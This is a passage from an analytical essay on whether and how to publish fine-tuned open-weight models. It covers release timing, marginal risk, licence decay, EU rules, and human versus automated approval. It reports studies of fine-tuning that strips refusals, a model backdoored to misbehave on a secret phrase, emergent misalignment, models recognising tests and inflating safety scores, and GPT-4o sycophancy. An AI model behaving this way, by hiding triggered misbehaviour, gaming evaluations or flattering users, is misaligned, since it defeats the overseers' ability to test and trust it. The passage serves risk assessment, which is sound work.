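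When Commey combines all the terms, the best policy under the baseline assumptions is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it about 1.7 years later. The length of that delay means little, because it is close to the two-year limit that Commey imposed. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, permanent control is third, and publication with minimal safeguards is last. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards is best in 43.6 per cent, defenders-first in 31.3 per cent and permanent control in 18.3 per cent. These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent control rises to 32.3 per cent when Commey widens the range of assumptions and falls to 7.7 per cent when Commey narrows it.

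The defenders-first policy adds a second way for a delay to be useful. Besides producing information, it can give people time to prepare. But they have to finish before attackers find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, the chance that they do so within a window of length τ, before attackers have a substitute, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's baseline values, a one-year window succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), the chance is only 11 per cent, and even an endless window would barely improve it. A developer who promises defenders a head start should therefore be able to say what they will do with it and how long that will take.

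The baseline rates are illustrative assumptions for a powerful model that is hard to replace, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how long each group needs to find a substitute. Most fine-tuned models are easier to replace if they start from public weights and ordinary data, so publishing them adds little for anyone able to repeat the training. But an unskilled user who would never have trained the model still gains nearly everything it offers.

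### When many developers can each publish

If several developers have similar models, the most optimistic of them can publish even if all the others think it is a bad idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many harmful initiatives even if everyone involved is trying to do good. Each person's estimate of an initiative's value has some random error, and the person with the most optimistic error acts.

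If each of *N* developers has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an initiative's true value is −1 and developers' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the initiative to be beneficial. The chance that at least one makes a harmful release is about 50 per cent with four developers and about 97 per cent with 20.

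As a remedy, each developer could assume that its own estimate will decide the outcome only if it is the highest, and correct for this. Under further assumptions about how often initiatives are good or bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how favourable an estimate should be before someone acts on it. A single developer can act on any estimate above zero, but with two developers the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. The developers could also share their evidence or hold a vote.

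The example fits less well when a team has fine-tuned a model on its own private data. No other developer can publish that model, so there is no curse between developers, but there may still be one inside the team. If five people can each upload to the public repository and each makes an independent judgement, the chance that someone publishes a harmful model is about 58 per cent, using the same numbers. If one named person decides, it is 16 per cent, even if that person's judgement is no better than the others'. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person decides, which removes the bias towards acting but doesn't prevent that person's own mistakes. A majority vote among the five would lower the figure to about 3 per cent if their errors were independent, but colleagues who have read the same test report are likely to make some of the same errors.

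The reverse problem occurs when all five must approve. If the release would be beneficial, with a true value of +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one person blocks it. Adding people with a veto therefore makes both harmful and beneficial releases less likely.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, as one of many people who did good by acting against their peers' views. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. The historical record is too selective to settle the disagreement. It is also weak evidence about AI developers, who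 often have commercial reasons to publish as well as concern for the common good.

If one of 20 developers is almost certain to publish an equivalent model soon, the other 19 prevent little harm by waiting. For waiting to prevent more, all 20 would have to keep an agreement to wait, or the developer that waits would need a model that the others can't match.

### How much evidence it takes to block a release

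Some supporters of open weights think the burden of proof should be on those who want to stop a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that governments should block a release only in exceptional cases. They would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just send people to another country or website. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm that much easier, though he expected one eventually would. He accepts that publication is effectively irreversible and calls this the strongest argument for restriction.

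Bans are also hard to undo. The CGO's *Regulatory real options* applies option value to regulation itself and observes that governments rarely repeal rules. On this reasoning, a government unsure about a ban has a reason to wait for more information before imposing one.

But blocking a model for good requires much stronger evidence than delaying it for a test. In the example with a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,000, never releasing the model is better than releasing it now only if the chance of harm is above about 9 per cent. An 18-day delay for a perfect test is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.5 per cent. A developer can therefore accept Buytaert's high standard for government bans and still hold a model back for testing on much weaker evidence. Buytaert himself makes developers responsible for testing and release decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* is stricter, calling it irresponsible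 to release weights that could be used to create weapons of mass destruction. It asks for thorough testing and independent evaluation even if developers only suspect such capabilities.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander is willing to let society learn from experience. He expects open-weight models to cause some harm, probably through hacking, and expects governments to react quickly after the first serious incident. He thinks campaigners should use their political influence to push for advance restrictions only where waiting for a first incident would be too late, as with a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take over. He acknowledges that bioterrorism might not fit his argument, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast that a large attack might become possible before a small one has served as a warning.

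Even if a warning comes in time, it helps only with models that developers haven't published yet.

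## What a fine-tuned model adds to the risk

When a team fine-tunes a public model, anyone can already download the base model, so the team should count only the harm that releasing the new model would add. The added harm is close to zero for many fine-tuned models but large for a few, and safety tests of the base model don't show which ones.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the *marginal risk* of open models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a high-level consensus had formed by January 2025 that openness should be judged by marginal risk. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

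The framework of Kapoor and colleagues has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Suppose a team has fine-tuned a public model to write sales emails and worries that fraudsters will use it for phishing. It could work through the steps like this:

1. Specify the threat. Fraudsters send personalised emails to a bank's customers.
2. Assess the risk without the new model. The fraudsters can already use the base model, a hosted chatbot or a template.
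3. Assess existing defences, such as spam filters and two-step logins.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The team asks the base model and the fine-tuned model for the same emails and has volunteers judge which are more convincing.
5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. If spam filters catch the new emails as often as the old ones, little has changed.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that all the test emails were in English.

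Few studies do all of this. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past research had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They think this explains some of the disagreement about open models, because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions about the rest.

### The case for treating fine-tuned models lightly

Fine-tuning is cheap. Anyone with the base model, similar data and a rented graphics processor can produce something close to the team's model, so keeping it private stops only people unwilling to do that work. Attackers have no use for a court summariser with slightly weaker refusals, because they can remove the base model's refusals directly.

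Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples can make a chat model much more likely to give harmful replies. They fine-tuned two chat models on 10 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then gave them 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than $0.20 to fine-tune, and from 0.3 to 50 per cent for the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. With 50 examples, Llama-2 reached 80.3 per cent.

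For most fine-tuned models, the argument that other people could do the same fine-tuning is a good reason to avoid a long review. But it assumes that they have the data and the skill. Nobody outside a company can repeat a run on its private messages. And suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could download it, but only 50 of them could do the fine-tuning themselves. Publication then gives the model to 950 people who would not otherwise have it, unless an equivalent is already public.

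The argument also leaves out accidents. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, but someone who gets dangerous advice from a support assistant hasn't misused it. For accidents, the fair comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the model that person would otherwise have used, which may well be the base model with its refusals intact.

### Safeguards lost by accident

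Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training even if the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models for a single pass over each of three datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images. The table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that received the worst rating.

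| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. The model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may work against its refusals. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning appeared more affected than others, so a model can score well on average and still be weak in one category.

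Adding refusal examples to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. With 1,000, it was 22.1 per cent, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Screening the training data for harmful text wouldn't have prevented the problem, since Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary material.

These models are now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a model fine-tuned in 2026 will behave. The experiment is more useful as a reason to repeat the base model's refusal tests after fine-tuning, which a team can automate.

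Refusal tests can miss harmful behaviour if the team fine-tunes on data from strangers. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the worst-rated replies to 4.2 per cent of the ordinary test requests, and to 63.3 per cent when they added the phrase. A team that ran only the ordinary test would have thought the model was almost as safe as the original.

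### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to its new task. In early 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

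In the study, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough, and the model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming its user. The 20 per cent figure depends partly on the choice of questions, since it was about 6 per cent on a wider set chosen in advance.

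Other groups have found the effect with different data and much smaller models. In June 2025, a team led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In one of their models, training a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to produce it. The same month, OpenAI researchers reported that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

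All these experiments used deliberately bad data, so they don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this result. It is probably rare for a translation adapter trained on decent texts. That is less certain for a support assistant trained on old chat logs, which may include staff brushing customers off or misleading them about refunds. Refusal tests could also miss the change. Betley's models still refused many harmful requests, and the bad behavior appeared in their answers to harmless questions.

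*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure organisations can use to check for such changes. The organisation fine-tunes the model twice with the same settings and the same amount of data, once with the questionable part and once without it. This separates the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The organisation then puts the same set of questions to both versions and to the unmodified model, running each model twice on the same server. Differences between two runs of the same model show how much of the variation is noise.

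Under the procedure, an organisation that finds no change should also report how high the rate of bad replies could still be. For example, if none of 300 independent replies is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Training every model twice would be excessive for a team with 200 models a year, but it makes sense for the few whose data is concerning.

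### Worst-case testing

Tests of a finished model show how it behaves before anyone modifies it. A developer about to publish weights also needs to know what the model could do after someone retrains it for misuse, and can find out by privately retraining it that way first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, and calls the method *malicious fine-tuning*.

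OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards desired answers. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. Next, they trained it further in biology using a web browser and in cybersecurity using a command line. OpenAI didn't publish the modified weights.

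Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with two kinds of baseline. The first was the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which showed what publication would add to the models people could already download. The second was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. A model rated "High" in biology makes novices meaningfully more able to create known biological threats.

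In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of the tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests in which the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

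The cybersecurity training, which used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, had little effect. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither change helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model hadn't refused the test tasks and browsing was rarely useful. The model failed for more general reasons, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and extra hacking practice did little to correct them.

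OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and, according to OpenAI, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either subject, even after this training. The testers and reviewers all worked for the company that wanted to publish the model, but OpenAI also consulted outsiders and published its method, so others can criticise the design.

Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools they gave the model were basic. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and makes gpt-oss's contribution look larger than it was. The baselines are from August 2025, so a developer repeating the test now would have to compare its model with current ones.

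They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but a series of such releases can reach a dangerous level. If every release adds 2 points on a test of dangerous knowledge, the tenth is 20 points above where the series started. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the models already available.

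A small team can't spend millions on this, and for most fine-tuned models it doesn't need to. If the base is public, an attacker could give it the same malicious training. The amount the team's model adds is

score(fine-tuned model after malicious training) − score(base model after the same training)

To measure the added risk, evaluators can compare the fine-tuned model with its base after giving both the same malicious training. Using the untouched base instead would also count skill that the malicious training supplied. For a translation adapter, the difference between the two retrained models should be about zero. If the team's own data taught the model something useful to an attacker, some of that should show up in the difference.

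### Matching the tests to the model

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for risks specific to published weights. They propose proportional evaluation for open-weight models and set out four approaches to it. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four, and most met none. A team that fine-tunes a public model therefore shouldn't assume that the base model's developer has done these evaluations.

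*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a rule that would suit a team with many models. The amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how hard the change is to understand, and how much the developer wants to claim for the model. The team can reuse its test questions and scoring method, but it needs new results whenever a model has changed materially. Under this rule, a support assistant retrained on another month of similar messages needs less retesting than the team's first model trained on medical records.

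The type of change also matters. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), a new model trained to imitate another model's output may need assessment as a separate product, while a compressed copy may count as a modified version of the original. Merging several models calls for a full round of tests, because the developer can't undo one model's contribution and keep the rest. Adapters are easier to reverse, since a user can remove one and get the base model back.

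### Restrictions that disappear

Licences for open-weight models often forbid certain uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares several models' use policies. Those for Llama 4, Gemma and DeepSeek all prohibit breaking the law and spreading misinformation, and DeepSeek's also prohibits military use. People who publish a fine-tuned version generally have to restate the terms on the new model's page, but many don't.

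Xu, Ye and Zhou (2026) measured the result by auditing 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, they report that evidence of restrictions has a half-life of 1.31 derivation steps, where each step is one model made from another. If the decay is steady, about 59 per cent of the evidence survives one step and about 20 per cent survives three. Beyond seven generations, at least 80 per cent of models lack enough public evidence to determine what rules apply.

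Two other studies show how this happens. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that half of the models made directly from Gemma models lose their licence information. Other publishers apply the wrong label, such as Apache 2.0 on a model based on Llama 3. Of 908,449 models with a recorded parent or child, 55.46 per cent had at least one compliance risk or conflicting label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when Gemma's licence changes between a model and its derivative, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions.

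A missing label mainly affects honest users, who may break terms they have never seen. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders to use contracts or access gates as well as a licence if they need others to comply. The team publishing a fine-tuned model has a simpler remedy. Software can look up the base model's licence and stop the upload if the new model's page lists a different licence or none.

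### When EU law treats the modifier as the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties including documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicative test for whether someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

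Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of this. Suppose the support assistant's 8,000 training examples average 500 tokens, the word pieces that language models process. Three passes over the examples use 12 million tokens. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of that is 5 trillion, more than 400,000 times what the team used. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this ratio is a fair guide to the difference in computing power.

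The test is easy to apply but is a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with 10 examples, which would fall far below the threshold, while long, harmless training in a new language might exceed it.

The Act uses another test for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical products. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the same article, anyone who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by turning a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool, also becomes its provider. Among other duties, a provider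 must declare how accurate the system is, though under a 2026 amendment this duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer can then retrain the device's model without a new marketing submission, as long as it follows the plan and the new version meets criteria set in advance.

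### Five fine-tuned models

The table below sorts five examples roughly from low to high stakes. In each case, the base model is already public.

| Fine-tuned model | Could outsiders repeat it? | What publication could add | What to assess first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation adapter | Yes, with public texts | Translation errors, perhaps weaker refusals | Translation quality, refusals and licence |
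| Medical assistant | In part, depending on the data | Bad advice to people who trust it | Medical accuracy, behaviour on unrelated questions and legal status |
| Model trained on private messages | No | Exposure of personal details | What it reveals about people in the training data |
| Model with refusals removed | Yes, cheaply | Ready-made access for unskilled users | What the base can do, and whether an equivalent is already public |
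| Security model near the frontier | Few could | New skill for attackers, and for defenders | Worst-case performance against the retrained base and current rivals |

The translation adapter is the typical case. Its most likely fault is poor translation, which the team can test automatically along with the refusals.

The medical assistant poses little risk of misuse, but the people using it may be ill and unable to tell when it is wrong. Turner and Soligo's experiment gives another reason to check the training data, since bad medical advice in it may affect more than the model's medical answers. If the assistant is meant for diagnosis or treatment, the rules for medical devices may apply regardless of the marginal risk.

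Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is least reassuring for the model trained on private messages, because the base wasn't trained on them. The team has a good reason to keep the weights private unless it can show that the model doesn't repeat personal details.

The added risk from publishing a model with its refusals removed depends almost entirely on its base model. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of such models, so one more version of a weak or old base changes very little. The first such version of a much more capable base could matter a great deal to people who couldn't have made it themselves. Testing whether these models refuse is pointless because their makers have removed the refusals.

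A security model near the frontier could help companies find flaws in their own software, and attackers could use it to find the same flaws. The gpt-oss result suggests that training on competition puzzles may add little to a model that is already good at general tasks. But a team that can build a near-frontier security model may also have records of real, unpatched vulnerabilities. Wallace and colleagues had no such data, so their weak cybersecurity result offers little reassurance about a model trained on it.

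## Whether a person or an automatic test should decide

Software can run many of the checks described so far. It can score translations, count refusals and compare licences, then publish whatever passes. The argument for having a person decide anyway goes like this:

1. Nobody can recall published weights once others have copied them.
2. Automatic tests miss some harms that matter.
3. A person can notice some of the harms that tests miss, and can answer for the choice.
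4. So a person should approve each model before it becomes public.

The argument depends most on whether reviewers notice problems that tests miss, and the evidence that they do is weaker than the evidence that tests miss problems.

### What irreversibility supports by itself

Irreversibility is a reason to demand stronger evidence before publishing. It isn't a reason to prefer a person's judgement to a test's.

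In the earlier example with a benefit of 100 and a permanent loss of 1,000, publishing was better than never publishing only if the chance of harm was below about 9 per cent. If the team could withdraw a harmful model and keep the loss to 20, it could accept a chance of harm of up to about 83 per cent. So a team that can't withdraw a model has to be much surer that it is harmless before publishing it.

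But a program can apply a 9 per cent limit as well as a person. The team could raise the pass mark, add tests or repeat them without having anyone approve individual models. A stricter standard is a reason for human approval only if the tests go wrong in ways that a person would notice.

### What tests miss

Some test results depend on chance. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two methods from 2024 for making a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. One, RepNoise, scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times. At two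 of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the protection. The other method, TAR, also failed in some runs when only the random seed changed.

Those defences are now two years old, and the results don't show how well newer ones work, but the statistical problem remains. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a single run misses it 80 per cent of the time, five runs miss it 33 per cent of the time and ten runs miss it 11 per cent of the time. A reviewer who relies on one run that happened to miss the attack will be as wrong as a program that does the same. Software can repeat the runs, so this is an argument for a better automatic test.

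A model that behaves differently during tests is harder to correct for. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognize a test.

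Small open-weight models, which small teams often fine-tune, are worse at recognising when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models, and those with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On a set of prompts that separated format from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models turned out to be recognising a benchmark's format rather than its purpose.

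Nayan and colleagues also measured how often 35 models complied with harmful requests. The average rate was 18.0 per cent. It fell to 13.2 per cent when they added that a grader would assess the answer, so an obvious test could make a model seem somewhat safer than it is. But it fell further, to 12.2 per cent, when they said that the situation was real. The models were sensitive to how a request was presented, not only to whether it seemed to be a test.

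Safety scores for the most capable models can be unusable because the models recognise the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it recognised the tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises other studies that associate such remarks with more refusals and inflated safety scores. A program with a fixed pass mark would have accepted the score unless someone had added a rule for this case. A model may recognise a human tester's typed questions too, but the tester can also use the model for ordinary work, which looks less like a test.

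Tests also miss harms that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT so eager to please that it fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. The automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

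### What people notice, and what they do about it

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers spent time talking to the model and reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't flag sycophancy as the reason. The test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease. It began rolling the update back three days later and has since called the launch a mistake.

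Some people noticed something that the measurements had missed, but others overruled them because the measurements looked good. Requiring human approval wouldn't have changed the outcome, because humans did approve the launch. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block future launches over such warnings, even when the measurements look good. It could also restore the previous version for its users, which a publisher of weights can't do.

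A reviewer can also notice things that don't show up in a model's answers. Someone who knows the company may recognise a batch of training messages as coming from customers who were promised confidentiality, even though the dataset's label says only "support". Software can check the label but not whether it is complete. Reviewers can still miss problems, however. The model in the earlier experiment misbehaved only after a secret phrase, which a person chatting with it would have been very unlikely to type.

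When the tests and the reviewer disagree, the reviewer may defer to the tests. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Overruling a passing test result also takes extra effort if a reviewer can approve a model with one click but has to write a report to reject it.

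The size of the effect varies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, counting those who gave their own answer first and then switched to the AI's wrong one. The rates in the two samples were 9.0 and 3.9 per cent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully. This is encouraging for teams whose reviewer knows the subject and has a stake in the result.

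People also pay less attention when they have to approve many things, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks users to approve individual actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

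For a team that already runs automatic tests, adding human testers is useful mainly if they catch what the tests miss. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5 per cent. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 per cent with the classifier alone to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code. Approving four models a week is also very different from approving fifty commands in an afternoon. In Anthropic's usage data, people rejected 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although plans may also need correcting more often. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

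Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a broader case against relying on human approval. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. London police officers judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode risk assessment software, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people it had recommended for release. Explanations of an algorithm's output didn't reliably help and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this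 bias.

Green's second criticism is that human oversight can make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and that it shifts blame from the managers who chose the system to front-line staff with little power. Similarly, a small team might neglect its tests because someone looks at every model anyway, then blame that person when something goes wrong, even though they had only ten minutes per model.

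Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A release reviewer's task is easier in one respect, because the reviewer can try out the model. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He wants agencies to justify in writing any use of an algorithm, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. He doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms.

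A team can collect this evidence itself by slipping models with known faults into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer misses ten out of ten independent test cases, the true catch rate is probably below 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The person who writes the tests and sets the pass mark can be responsible for every model that passes, without approving each one. Naming a separate approver adds accountability only if that person has the time and knowledge to judge each model and the authority to refuse its release.

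### The case for automatic publication

Software applies the same pass mark to every model, even when a launch is due or the model belongs to a senior colleague. If the program requires a test before publication, nobody can forget to run it, as the WizardLM-2 team did with its toxicity test. The program also runs at night and during holidays, so users can get a useful translation model the next morning instead of after a three-week queue.

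Evidence from ordinary software offers little support for approval committees. *Streamlining change approval*, from the DORA research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside committees or senior managers hurt delivery performance, and that there was no evidence linking more formal external review to fewer failed changes. However, *Implementing technology change*, a review by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found higher success rates at firms with longer-established governance. The two findings are compatible because governance covers much more than approving individual changes, and both are correlations.

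sysdesign-wiki quotes the UK regulator as finding that change boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none in 2019. The quotation is second-hand, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers aren't paying attention. If 98 per cent of models are acceptable, a perfect reviewer will approve 98 per cent of them. These findings also concern changes that a company can often reverse, so they say little about how much review an irreversible step deserves.

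Automatic publication can also prevent selective reporting. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good models and tests them with a benchmark whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high. If the team publishes only that model and its score, outsiders won't know about the other 19. People may also hold back models that make their method or employer look bad. With a publication rule fixed before training, the disappointing models would be published too.

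This advantage shrinks if the rule publishes only models that score high on quality, because the software then makes a similar selection. Whether a person or an automatic test decides, a team can avoid most of the problem by publishing the scores of every model it trains, including those whose weights it keeps private.

### Approving a class of models once

Some researchers need weights that nobody has selected for quality. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for studying how language models develop during training, consists of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 sets of weights. The Allen Institute for AI has also published hundreds of checkpoints from its OLMo models. Reviewing all the Pythia checkpoints at two hours each would take 4,928 hours, more than two and a half years of full-time work. A reviewer who removed the bad ones would also make the series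 less useful, because researchers want to see how a model improves and where it goes wrong.

For a project like this, people can decide once whether a series with known data, model sizes and training methods is fit to publish, and its checkpoints can then be released without separate review. This is reasonable if the final model is the most capable of the series and the earlier ones were trained on only part of the same data, because an early checkpoint then adds little to the risk that people have already accepted.

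The reasoning fails for a checkpoint saved before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests, because that checkpoint may be more harmful than the final version. It also fails if someone adds new data halfway through the run. If people approve the series before training starts, they don't know what the final model can do. Waiting until the run has finished does little harm to a research project.

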